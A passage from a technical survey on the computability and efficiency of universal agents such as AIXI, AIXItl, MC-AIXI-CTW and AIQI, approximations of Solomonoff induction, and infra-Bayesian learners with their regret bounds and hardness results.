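Leike and Hutter prove that no program computes AIXI's actions, using an argument similar to Putnam's. If a program did, we could build an environment that runs it and gives no reward while the agent acts as the program does, but gives the maximum reward of 1 forever after the agent does anything else. This environment is computable, so it has some prior weight $w > 0$. AIXI acts as the program does, so it gets no reward and learns to expect none, and its expected reward eventually falls below $w$. But the environment is consistent with every percept so far, so its posterior weight is at least $w$, and deviating would be worth at least that much. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

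The table gives Leike and Hutter's upper bounds for several versions. An $\varepsilon$-optimal agent always has an expected reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

| Version | Exactly optimal | $\varepsilon$-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime | $\Delta^0_3$ | $\Delta^0_2$ |
| Infinite lifetime, rewards count only if the environment never ends | $\Delta^0_4$ | $\Delta^0_3$ |
| Infinite lifetime, all rewards count | $\Delta^0_3$ | $\Delta^0_2$ |
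| Known computable environment | $\Delta^0_2$ | $\Delta^0_1$ |

At level $\Delta^0_1$, a program computes the answer and stops. At $\Delta^0_2$, a program can keep revising its guess until it settles on the right answer, but nobody can tell when it has settled. At $\Delta^0_3$, the program also needs an oracle for the halting problem. At $\Delta^0_4$, the oracle must instead solve the halting problem for machines that already have the first oracle.

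Computing an exactly optimal action is harder than computing an $\varepsilon$-optimal one because actions can tie. If two actions have equal values, a program's estimates can keep switching which one ranks higher. An $\varepsilon$-optimal agent can take either action without resolving their order.

The second row follows Hutter's original definition for an infinite lifetime, which ignores the rewards from any program in the mixture that eventually stops producing percepts. An agent that follows this definition would choose a tiny reward in an environment that continues without further rewards over a reward of 1 in an environment that then ends. Counting all rewards corrects this and lowers the level.

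Leike and Hutter state that AIXI is not computable in the limit, but their lower bounds prove this only for the version in the second row, and only with certain universal computers. They argue that an ideal agent must be computable in the limit to be useful in practical research. The $\varepsilon$-optimal version in the third row meets this standard, which sets no limit on how long the guesses take to settle.

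### AIXItl

Hutter's AIXItl is a computable version that considers only programs of at most $l$ bits, each running for at most $t$ steps per action. Each program outputs an action and a number that is supposed to be a lower bound on its expected reward under the universal mixture. AIXItl works as follows:

1. It searches through all proofs up to some length and keeps each program for which it finds a proof that the program never overstates its value.
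2. In every step, it runs all the remaining programs on the history for $t$ steps each.
3. It takes the action of the program that outputs the highest number.

The proofs are necessary because otherwise a useless program could win by outputting a huge number.

Each action takes about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. With $t$ equal to a million and $l = 50$ bits, which is about six characters of text, a machine that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second needs about 19 minutes per action. With $l = 100$, it needs 40 billion years. The proof search happens only once, but if proofs can be 1,000 bits long, there are about $10^{301}$ candidates to check.

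AIXItl's optimality claim concerns the numbers that the programs output. For every history, AIXItl's number is at least as high as that of any program within the limits whose proof it has found. This doesn't guarantee more reward in the actual environment, and a program that acts very well but has no short proof contributes nothing. AIXItl also uses about $2^l$ times as much computation as each program it is compared with.

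### MC-AIXI-CTW

Veness and colleagues built the first practical approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, and tested it around 2010. It replaces the universal mixture with context tree weighting, using one tree for each bit of the percept. The agent's actions become part of the context for later predictions but don't change the trees' counts, so the trees predict what follows an action without predicting the action itself. With a context of 96 bits, each tree averages over more than $2^{2^{95}}$ models.

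Monte Carlo tree search replaces the search through all futures. Each simulation starts from the present and draws percepts from the mixture. Where the agent has simulated the possible actions before, it favours those that have earned high rewards or that it has rarely tried, and beyond that point it acts at random. The agent then uses the total reward to update its estimates for the actions along the way, and reverses the simulation's changes to the mixture's trees. As the number of simulations grows, the estimates approach those of a complete search with the same horizon.

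In the "tiger" problem, the agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one. With 25,000 simulations of 5 steps each and 9 bits per percept, each decision takes about 108 million updates to tree nodes, however long the agent has been running.

The nine test domains were three small mazes, two versions of the tiger problem, noughts and crosses against a random opponent, rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, Kuhn poker, and a version of Pacman in which the agent sees only its surroundings. The agent played close to optimally in all of them except Pacman, where the best possible score is unknown. The table lists what some of these results required.

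| Domain | Steps of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 |

MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat two earlier general-purpose learning agents wherever they could be compared. In most domains, building a search tree made little difference compared with trying each action and then continuing at random. The exception was the harder tiger problem, where the agent has to listen, stand up and then open a door. The full search got an average reward of 3.97 per step on this problem, while the simpler method averaged -0.97.

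In Pacman, the agent learned to find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill. Each step of the game takes 26 bits, so a 96-bit context covers less than four steps. Context trees also can't track parity over the whole past. Veness and colleagues considered it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle images or audio.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, called this work a practical breakthrough that answered the criticism that universal AI was only a theory. The work did show that an agent with AIXI's structure could run on an ordinary workstation, but that agent lacked the part that made AIXI universal.

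These approximations weaken the guarantees. If context trees can describe the environment, the agent's estimates of the value of any fixed policy converge to the true value, although the error bound grows with the cube of the planning horizon. Veness and colleagues also argue that average reward approaches the optimum in such environments if no mistake is permanent, but they acknowledge that the argument isn't fully rigorous. In AIXI, planning also determines when to explore, but that calculation was intractable here, so the agent explored by taking random actions.

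An agent can expand its class of models. Veness and colleagues note that a weighted average of two mixtures is itself a mixture over both classes. An agent can also add a single model while it is running. If the new model receives 1% of the total weight, the usual mixture bound guarantees that the mixture's later log loss is at most 4.6 nats more than that model's, and the guarantees for the older models worsen by 0.01 nats. But the agent has to run the new model in every simulated step, and these bounds apply to its forecasts, not its rewards.

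### Agents that predict their own actions

Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's uncomputable mixture over environments but replaces the search over future actions. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that Self-AIXI also maintains a Bayesian mixture over policies, weighting each policy by how well it has predicted the agent's own actions. Self-AIXI evaluates an action by assuming that it will afterwards act as this mixture predicts, so it doesn't need to find the best action at every future step.

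*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIQI, an agent that has no model of the environment. For each available action, AIQI predicts its total reward over the next $H$ steps. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small probability it acts at random. Since the reward total for one step is known only $H$ steps later, AIQI uses several predictors, each trained on totals spaced at least $H$ steps apart.

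Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually acts within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in every environment in its class. They extend the proof to a version of Self-AIXI with random exploration, because the original proof for Self-AIXI relied on assumptions that a critic had found unjustified. AIXI has no such guarantee, and Kim and Lee cite a theorem that no deterministic agent can have one for every $\varepsilon$ below $1/4$.

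The guarantee compares the agent only with the best policy from its current situation. If exploration has led the agent into a trap where no action earns anything, the agent still counts as optimal. The proof also gives no useful estimate of how long learning takes. With two actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and rewards discounted by 1% per step, the proof applies only once the predictor's error is below about $10^{-1680}$.

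Both results also require a *grain of truth*, meaning the agent's hypotheses must include a correct description of its own behaviour or of the rewards that follow from it. That behaviour in turn depends on the hypotheses. Kim and Lee satisfy this condition with a reflective oracle, a device that no ordinary program can replace. It answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

AIQI can also choose a worse action because of what it learns from another agent's record. Suppose always choosing action 1 earns 1 per episode, starting with any other action earns 0.3, and starting with action 1 but later switching earns nothing. If the other agent completed the sequence only 15% of the times it started with action 1, the average recorded reward for that start is 0.15, so AIQI would choose a different first action. AIXI learns how the environment works, so it can find the better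 plan whenever some policy is sure to succeed from the same record.

Kim and Lee tested a version of AIQI with context tree weighting on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and a 4-by-4 grid. It earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW in the same computing time because it does no planning. On the grid, they cut MC-AIXI-CTW's simulations from 500 to 40 per action to save time, and they note that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with far more computation.

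The table compares the guarantees of these agents.

| Agent | Average reward under its prior | Accurate forecasts | Near-optimal actions in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Highest possible | For its own actions, in any computable environment | Not with every prior |
| AIXItl | Highest provable lower bound within its limits | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| MC-AIXI-CTW | Near the best only with enough simulations and a long enough horizon | If context trees fit the environment | If trees fit and no mistake is permanent (partly informal argument) |
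| Self-AIXI with exploration | Eventually within $\varepsilon$ of the best | With a grain of truth | Within $\varepsilon$, with a grain of truth |
| AIQI | Eventually within $\varepsilon$ of the best | Only of its own reward totals, with a grain of truth | Within $\varepsilon$, with a grain of truth |

### Neural networks trained on random programs

A universal distribution is easy to sample from but hard to condition on data. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to do the conditioning. They ran random programs with limits on length and running time, and the networks learned to predict the output one symbol at a time. Average log loss is lowest when the forecasts match those of the mixture that generated the data, so a perfectly trained network would give the mixture's forecasts. Most of the computation happens once, during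 training.

The convergence proof assumes unlimited data, a network that can represent the mixture, and a training method that finds it. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the last two assumptions unrealistic. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient network can match the mixture on every source.

The best test used tree sources, for which context tree weighting gives the exact answer. The largest Transformers and LSTMs tested matched context tree weighting on sequences of 256 symbols from trees of depth up to 24. Large Transformers trained on the output of random programs also did well on other tasks, but that doesn't show how close they came to the universal mixture.

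Even a small error in training can matter a great deal. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose expected total log loss is at most $\eta$ bits above the mixture's. For a source with prior weight $w$, they prove that its total squared error is at most about

$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac1w + \frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

The exact mixture has only the first term, with a slightly smaller constant. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $w = 2^{-20}$, the first term inside the brackets is 20 and the second is about 10,500.

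Li and Teng show that errors of this size can occur. Suppose a sequence starts with a string that has probability $2^{-20}$ under the mixture. Replacing the next 10,485 forecasts after this string with 50/50 forecasts raises the expected log loss by at most 0.01 bits, because the string is so rare. On a source that always produces this sequence, the predictor's total squared error is more than 5,200. The extra error averaged over all sources by their prior weights is only of order $\eta$, so a network can have an excellent average score and still predict badly on rare sources.

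### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim to prove that training a language model approximates the universal prior and that the model's predictions approximate Solomonoff's. They use the model to compress a text $x$ and treat the compressed text and decoding instructions as a program. They then add up $2^{-\text{length}}$ over such programs with different random seeds to get a new prior, $\overline M(x)$.

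Their proof shows that $\overline M(x) \le M(x)$, because Solomonoff's sum includes these programs among many others. Better training compresses the text further and raises $\overline M(x)$, but $\overline M(x)$ may still be far below $M(x)$. The ratio $\overline M(x1)/\overline M(x)$ can be a poor forecast even if both terms are valid lower bounds.

The construction also leaves out the model's size. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters takes 16 billion bits to write down, which would multiply its prior weight by $2^{-16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. Wan and Mei avoid this penalty by building the trained model into the universal computer. The same can be done with any computable predictor, including one that always forecasts one half, so the inequality isn't evidence that language models are special.

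Wan and Mei then cite the bound on Solomonoff's total prediction error to explain how models learn from examples in a prompt. That bound holds for $M$ but not for $\overline M$, and no language model can satisfy it for all computable sources, by Putnam's argument. Wan and Mei also report that models classified text better when prompted with examples they had been unsure about. This result may be useful, but it doesn't test whether the models' forecasts resemble Solomonoff's.

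There is better support for the weaker claim that training on log loss pushes a model towards the Bayesian mixture over the sources of its training data. The experiments with tree sources show that large networks can get very close to such a mixture. A language model's sources are mostly human writing, and none of these proofs shows that those sources are distributed like the output of random programs.

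## What do infra-Bayesian learners have to compute?

A learner that runs every hypothesis in its class needs more computation than any one of them. Its class therefore can't include environments as complex as the learner, and the usual realizable guarantees don't cover environments outside the class. Vanessa Kosoy makes this argument in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a programme for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. The real world falls outside the class because it contains the learner itself, and often other agents at least as complex.

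The problem arises when two learners face each other. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while Bob simulates Alice, neither simulation ends. Kosoy and Pathak describe another version, in which each player assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against the whole class may have to lie outside it, in which case at least one player's assumption is false. Reflective oracles avoid this problem, but only if all the agents use the same oracle.

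An agnostic guarantee needs no such assumption. But when a learner observes only the result of the action it takes, agnostic regret can grow with the square root of the number of policies it is compared with, which makes the guarantee useless for a huge class.

*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory developed mainly by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, uses hypotheses that only partly describe the environment. Each hypothesis gives every action a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions. The environment may use any distribution in the set, switch distributions every round, and react to the learner. A household robot's hypothesis, for example, could give exact probabilities for how objects move but only a range of probabilities for what people do. The learner values an action by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set.

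*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates this rule with an experiment in which people usually pay less for a bet on an urn of unknown composition than for the same bet on an urn that is half red and half black. Suppose a bet pays $100 for a correct guess of the colour, and the unknown urn's share of red balls is between 40% and 60%. Under the worst-case rule, a bet on either colour is worth $40, compared with $50 for the known urn. No single probability of drawing red gives these values, because the two bets on the unknown urn would then be worth $100 together, not $80.

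### How the average acquires an inner minimisation

An infra-Bayesian learner can still give its hypotheses prior weights $w(h)$ and average over them. It computes a worst case within each hypothesis first, so the value of action $a$ is

$$\sum_h w(h)\,\min_{P \in h(a)} \mathbb{E}_P[\text{reward}].$$

Suppose there are two arms that pay 1 or 0, and two hypotheses about their chances of paying.

| | First arm | Second arm |
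|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Hypothesis B | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Value with equal weights | 0.45 | 0.30 |

With equal weights, the learner pulls the first arm. It switches to the second only if A's weight exceeds 0.8.

The minimisation is trivial here because the worst case is the lower end of each interval. In general, the learner must solve an optimisation problem for every hypothesis and action, then search for the best action.

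Updating also changes, because a hypothesis no longer gives each observation a single probability. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains the infra-Bayesian rule. For each distribution, the agent keeps the part that agrees with the observation and adds up the expected reward from the outcomes the observation ruled out. This keeps its later choices consistent with the plan it would have made at the start.

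For example, suppose one distribution assigned probability 0.3 to the observation, and the excluded outcomes contribute 0.35 to its expected reward. For another distribution, the figures are 0.6 and 0.2. If a plan earns $v$ from now on under both, its values before rescaling are $0.3v + 0.35$ and $0.6v + 0.2$. The first is lower when $v$ is above 0.5, and the second is lower when $v$ is below 0.5. The worst distribution therefore depends on the plan, so the agent has to keep both.

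### Regret bounds that leave computation aside

In a *robust bandit*, the learner picks an arm $x$, an adversary picks a distribution from the true hypothesis's credal set for that arm, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution. The reward is a known function of the arm and the outcome. If $V^*$ is the highest worst-case value of any arm under the true hypothesis, regret over $T$ rounds is $TV^*$ minus the learner's expected total reward. Smoothed adversaries are a special case in which the learner knows the credal set.

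Kosoy's learner keeps every hypothesis that is still compatible with the data and picks the one that promises the highest worst-case value. It plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome rules out a substantial part of the remaining set. If $D_Z$ numbers describe a hypothesis and each hypothesis imposes $D_W$ linear conditions on the average outcome, regret is of order

$$\frac{R}{S}\,D_Z^2\,D_W^{5/6}\,\sqrt T,$$

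up to logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with $T$. Here $R$ depends on the scale of the hypotheses. The number $S$ is small if some hypothesis's conditions come close to merely touching the edge of the outcome set, where a small error can greatly change which outcomes are possible. The thesis leaves the cost of running this learner for later study.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) reduces $D_Z^2$ to $D_Z$ with a forecaster that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor, and the market's forecast for an action minimises the wealth-weighted average of the squared distances from the forecast to the bettors' credal sets. Total wealth stays constant whatever happens, so the forecasts can't stay far from the true hypothesis's credal sets. If they did, its bettor would eventually own more than all the money in the market.

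The market also needs a pessimistic bettor. If the true hypothesis only guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 and the actual reward is always 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but still too high. The pessimist profits by betting against such forecasts, which keeps them from persisting.

With $N$ hypotheses, the total squared error is at most $\ln(2N/\delta)$ with probability $1-\delta$. For $N = 2^{100}$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that is about 75. But, as in an ordinary mixture, calculating each forecast directly requires including every hypothesis.

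Appel and Kosoy also consider environments with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, in which the adversary influences every transition between states. Their regret bound over $T$ episodes is of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, compared with an earlier bound that grows as $T^{2/3}$. With ten states and four actions, the new bound becomes lower only after about 40 million episodes, if we ignore constants and logarithms and put rewards on the same scale. They don't address computational efficiency and leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve $\sqrt T$ regret in this setting.

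### A polynomial-time learner

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave a polynomial-time learner for a special case. The set of arms $x$ and the set of outcomes $y$ are each a Euclidean ball, and the reward is linear, $r(x,y) = a \cdot x + b \cdot y$. Each hypothesis is a system of linear equations $Cy + Bx + d = 0$ constraining the average outcome, and the adversary may use any distribution whose average satisfies them. The equations must also not be in the near-tangent position that makes $S$ small.

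For example, let the arm be a number $x$ between $-1$ and 1, let the outcome be a point in a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin, and let the reward be the point's height. If the true hypothesis fixes the average horizontal position at $0.6x$, the adversary can choose any average height on the vertical line segment inside the disc at that position. At $x = 0$, the worst height is $-1$. At $x = 1$, the segment is shorter and the worst height is $-0.8$, so $x = 1$ is a better arm than $x = 0$ even though the reward doesn't depend on $x$ directly.

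The learner combines the arm and the outcome into one vector $w = (1, x, y)$ with $q$ coordinates. The true equations confine the average of $w$ to an unknown flat subspace. Without noise, the learner could simply collect the directions it has seen. With noise, it keeps an ellipsoid that grows in the directions it observes. A matrix $V$, initially the identity, describes the ellipsoid, and the quantity

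$$p(x,y) = w^\top V^{-1} w$$

is small for familiar combinations of arm and outcome. The learner never has to learn directions that the adversary doesn't use.

After rescaling both balls to radius 1, the learner plays the arm with the highest score

$$U(x) = \min_y \big[r(x,y) + \lambda\,p(x,y)\big].$$

Because of the penalty $\lambda p$, bad outcomes in unfamiliar directions count less in the minimum, so the learner rates an arm optimistically until evidence counts against it. The learner plays the chosen arm for $n$ rounds, until $n\,p(x,\bar y)$ reaches 1, where $\bar y$ is the average outcome so far. It then adds $n\bar w\bar w^\top$ to $V$, where $\bar w = (1,x,\bar y)$, and chooses again.

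The regret bound rests on one inequality. With high probability, the worst-case value $v^*(x)$ of every arm satisfies

$$v^*(x) \le r(x,y) + c\sqrt{p(x,y)} \quad \text{for every outcome } y,$$

where $c$ grows only logarithmically with $T$. Since $\lambda p - c\sqrt p$ is never below $-c^2/(4\lambda)$, every arm's score is at least $v^*(x) - c^2/(4\lambda)$. The chosen arm has the highest score, so

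$$V^* - r(x,\bar y) \le \lambda\,p(x,\bar y) + \frac{c^2}{4\lambda}.$$

The stopping rule keeps $n\,p(x,\bar y)$ at 4 or less, so a block of $n$ rounds has regret of at most $4\lambda + nc^2/(4\lambda)$. Each completed block at least doubles the determinant of $V$, so there can be at most about $q\log_2(1+3T/q)$ completed blocks. With ten dimensions each for arms and outcomes, the limit is about 220 blocks in 10,000 rounds. Setting $\lambda$ to about $\sqrt T$ gives total regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate.

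An earlier version with blocks of fixed length had regret of order $T^{2/3}$. According to Kosoy and Pathak, the AI model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement to $\sqrt T$. But the constants are large. In the same ten-dimensional example, the explicit bound falls below the largest possible loss only after more than $10^{14}$ rounds, even with favourable values for the other parameters.

Choosing an arm means maximising over $x$ a score that is itself a minimum over $y$. The inner minimisation is convex, so duality turns it into a maximisation over a new vector $z = (z_0, z_X, z_D)$, and the learner has to solve

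$$\max_{x,\,z}\Big[a \cdot x + z_0 + z_X \cdot x - \|b + z_D\| - \frac{z^\top V z}{4\lambda}\Big].$$

Because of the product $z_X \cdot x$, this expression isn't concave, so a search that only moves uphill could stop at a poor solution. But the problem can be rewritten with a quadratic objective and six quadratic constraints, however many dimensions there are. Daniel Bienstock showed in 2016 how to solve problems with a fixed number of such constraints in polynomial time, to any desired accuracy. An error of $1/T$ per round adds at most 1 to the total regret over $T$ rounds.

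The learner thus stores one matrix instead of listing its infinitely many hypotheses, and it solves the inner minimisation as part of the quadratic problem.

### Where learning becomes hard

One quadratic constraint is enough to describe a ball, but a shape with corners can require many inequalities. Kosoy and Pathak prove that small changes to the setting make efficient learning impossible, unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP.

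| Arms | Outcomes | Equations | Efficient learner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Linear, as above | Yes |
| Simplex | Ball | Linear, as above | Yes |
| Ball | Simplex | Linear, as above | No |
| General polytope | Ball | Linear, as above | No |
| Ball | Ball | Trilinear | No |

A *simplex* is a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions. A simplex of arms is easy because the learner can treat its few corners as ordinary arms.

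The hardness proofs start with *planning*, which means finding the best arm when the hypothesis is known. An efficient learner could also plan if we ran it in a simulation where the known hypothesis is true and the adversary always gives the worst outcome for the chosen arm. The strict definition of an efficient learner requires average regret to become small after polynomially many rounds, so the arm chosen in a random round is probably close to the best one. Therefore, if planning is NP-hard and the worst outcomes are easy to compute, learning must be hard too.

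When the set of outcomes is a simplex, planning can solve max-cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing a network in two to cut as many links as possible. An arm assigns a number to each link, and the squares of these numbers add up to at most 1. Each link adds its number to the total at one end and subtracts it from the total at the other. The adversary's equations make the worst-case reward proportional to the sum of the absolute values of these totals. If the best division cuts $M$ links, the largest possible sum is $2\sqrt M$. For a triangle, $M$ is 2 and the largest sum is about 2.83.

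In the polytope case, an arm assigns each node a number between $-1$ and 1, so the set of arms is a cube. The worst-case reward rises with the sum of squared differences across links. This sum is largest at a corner of the cube, where the values $-1$ and 1 divide the nodes into two groups. With 100 nodes, the cube has 200 faces but $2^{100}$ corners.

*Trilinear* constraints let the arm change the coefficients of the outcome in the equations. Planning can then require maximising a cubic polynomial over a ball, and the maximum can be used to calculate the size of the largest group of people in a network who are all friends with each other. The adversary has no control over the average outcome in this construction, so the difficulty comes entirely from choosing the arm.

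Easy planning doesn't guarantee easy learning either. In another example, each arm and each hypothesis is a group of $k$ people. A hypothesis guarantees that everyone in its group is friends with each other, and an arm's reward is the share of pairs in its group who are friends. Planning is trivial because the best arm is the hypothesis's own group. Learning is hard when the adversary picks a network that contains a group of $k$ mutual friends and shows the learner the whole network in every round. The learner has all the data it needs after the first round, but low regret requires finding such a group, which is NP-hard.

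### Experiments with small hypothesis classes

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. When they gave the agent ordinary probabilities instead of credal sets, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandit problems.

Another test used hypothesis A from the table above, with chances that could change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of 0.4. The Bayesian agents each put all their prior weight on one extreme pair of chances, and some preferred the first arm. This was a weak baseline, since an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge.

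Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave a visible $1 behind. The agent took only the closed box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is optimal. The agent was given the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

In the most informative test, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the arm that gave rewards more often also occasionally gave a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assumed the worst about whether the world was risky but used ordinary probabilities for which arm gave rewards more often. The Bayesian agents had a prior over both unknowns.

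| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct prior | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct prior | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always took the action with the highest expected reward. With the wrong prior, Thompson sampling, which acts on a random draw from the posterior, reduced the median regret only to 595.2. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6, equivalent to 99 pulls of the worse arm. The experiment therefore shows protection against a badly wrong prior, but no general advantage over Bayesian learning.

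It also provides little information about computational cost. Aryal and colleagues report no running times and leave large hypothesis classes for future work. The agent stores only the extreme points of each set of distributions, and updates never create new ones. In each round, it compares every candidate policy with every stored point. Combining $N$ hypotheses with two extreme points each into a single list could produce $2^N$ entries. Keeping the hypotheses separate requires only $2N$ evaluations per policy, but this still grows with $N$.

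### Priors that an agent could afford

A practical agent needs a rich class of hypotheses whose structure allows efficient computation. Adding time limits to Solomonoff's prior usually isn't enough. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, polynomial-time methods exist for some other priors, such as those over environments with few states. But these priors usually don't favour simple hypotheses, can't represent sophisticated models of the world, and assume that no mistake is permanent. Without that last assumption, even approximately optimal behaviour is NP-hard to compute for a small number of deterministic hypotheses.

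Kosoy has suggested combining simplicity with computational ease by drawing a program from a simplicity prior and passing its output through a random finite automaton. The program represents the laws of physics, which may be short but slow to compute. The automaton represents the translation from physics to the agent's observations, which must be fast even if it is long.

One objection is that the program could run every possible computation and leave the automaton to select the right one, which would make the simplicity prior pointless. Kosoy replies that a random automaton is very unlikely to contain the necessary selection rule. If the rule needs 100 particular states in an automaton of 1,000, the probability is roughly $10^{-300}$, compared with about $10^{-30}$ for specifying a 100-bit program directly. This answers the objection, but the proposed prior still isn't tractable, because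 its first step draws from Solomonoff's prior.

Kosoy also hopes to find *frugal compositional languages*, which would let an agent build complex hypotheses from simple parts while keeping the computation affordable.

Researchers disagree about whether an efficient agent would consider many hypotheses at all. In an online exchange with Kosoy, another researcher compared training a neural network to searching for the single most probable hypothesis, and suggested that efficient algorithms mostly run just one. If so, a safety method that compares many hypotheses could multiply the computation needed for every prediction. Kosoy answered that an efficient algorithm can probably consider several plausible hypotheses without running every one, for example by training a varied population of networks or by refining partial hypotheses step by step. The other researcher objected that nobody knows how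 to write such an algorithm, and Kosoy agreed that a solution was still far off.

The known algorithms don't settle the dispute. Context tree weighting averages over an enormous class, follow the perturbed leader uses one hypothesis at a time, and the ellipsoid learner does neither. Each depends on some special structure of its hypothesis class, and nobody has shown that a class rich enough for a general agent has such structure.

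### How strong are the guarantees?

Kosoy accepts that the best worst-case value is a weaker benchmark for a learner than the best arm in hindsight. If a hypothesis allows every reward between 0 and 1, its worst-case value is 0 and any learner has zero regret against it. Appel and Kosoy point out that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that a learner with low regret against all of them does about as well as the most favourable one guarantees. How useful this guarantee is therefore depends on the most informative true hypothesis in the class.

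Low regret against the best action in hindsight is a stronger standard that may be unattainable. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of environments with changing states in which this regret grows exponentially with episode length.

Learning can take exponentially long even when the environment has a short, exact description and no mistake is permanent. In an example from *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, an agent earns a reward only after entering a secret password, and a wrong attempt returns it to the start. A 40-bit password takes 40 steps to enter, but an agent with no other information needs about 550 billion attempts on average to find it.
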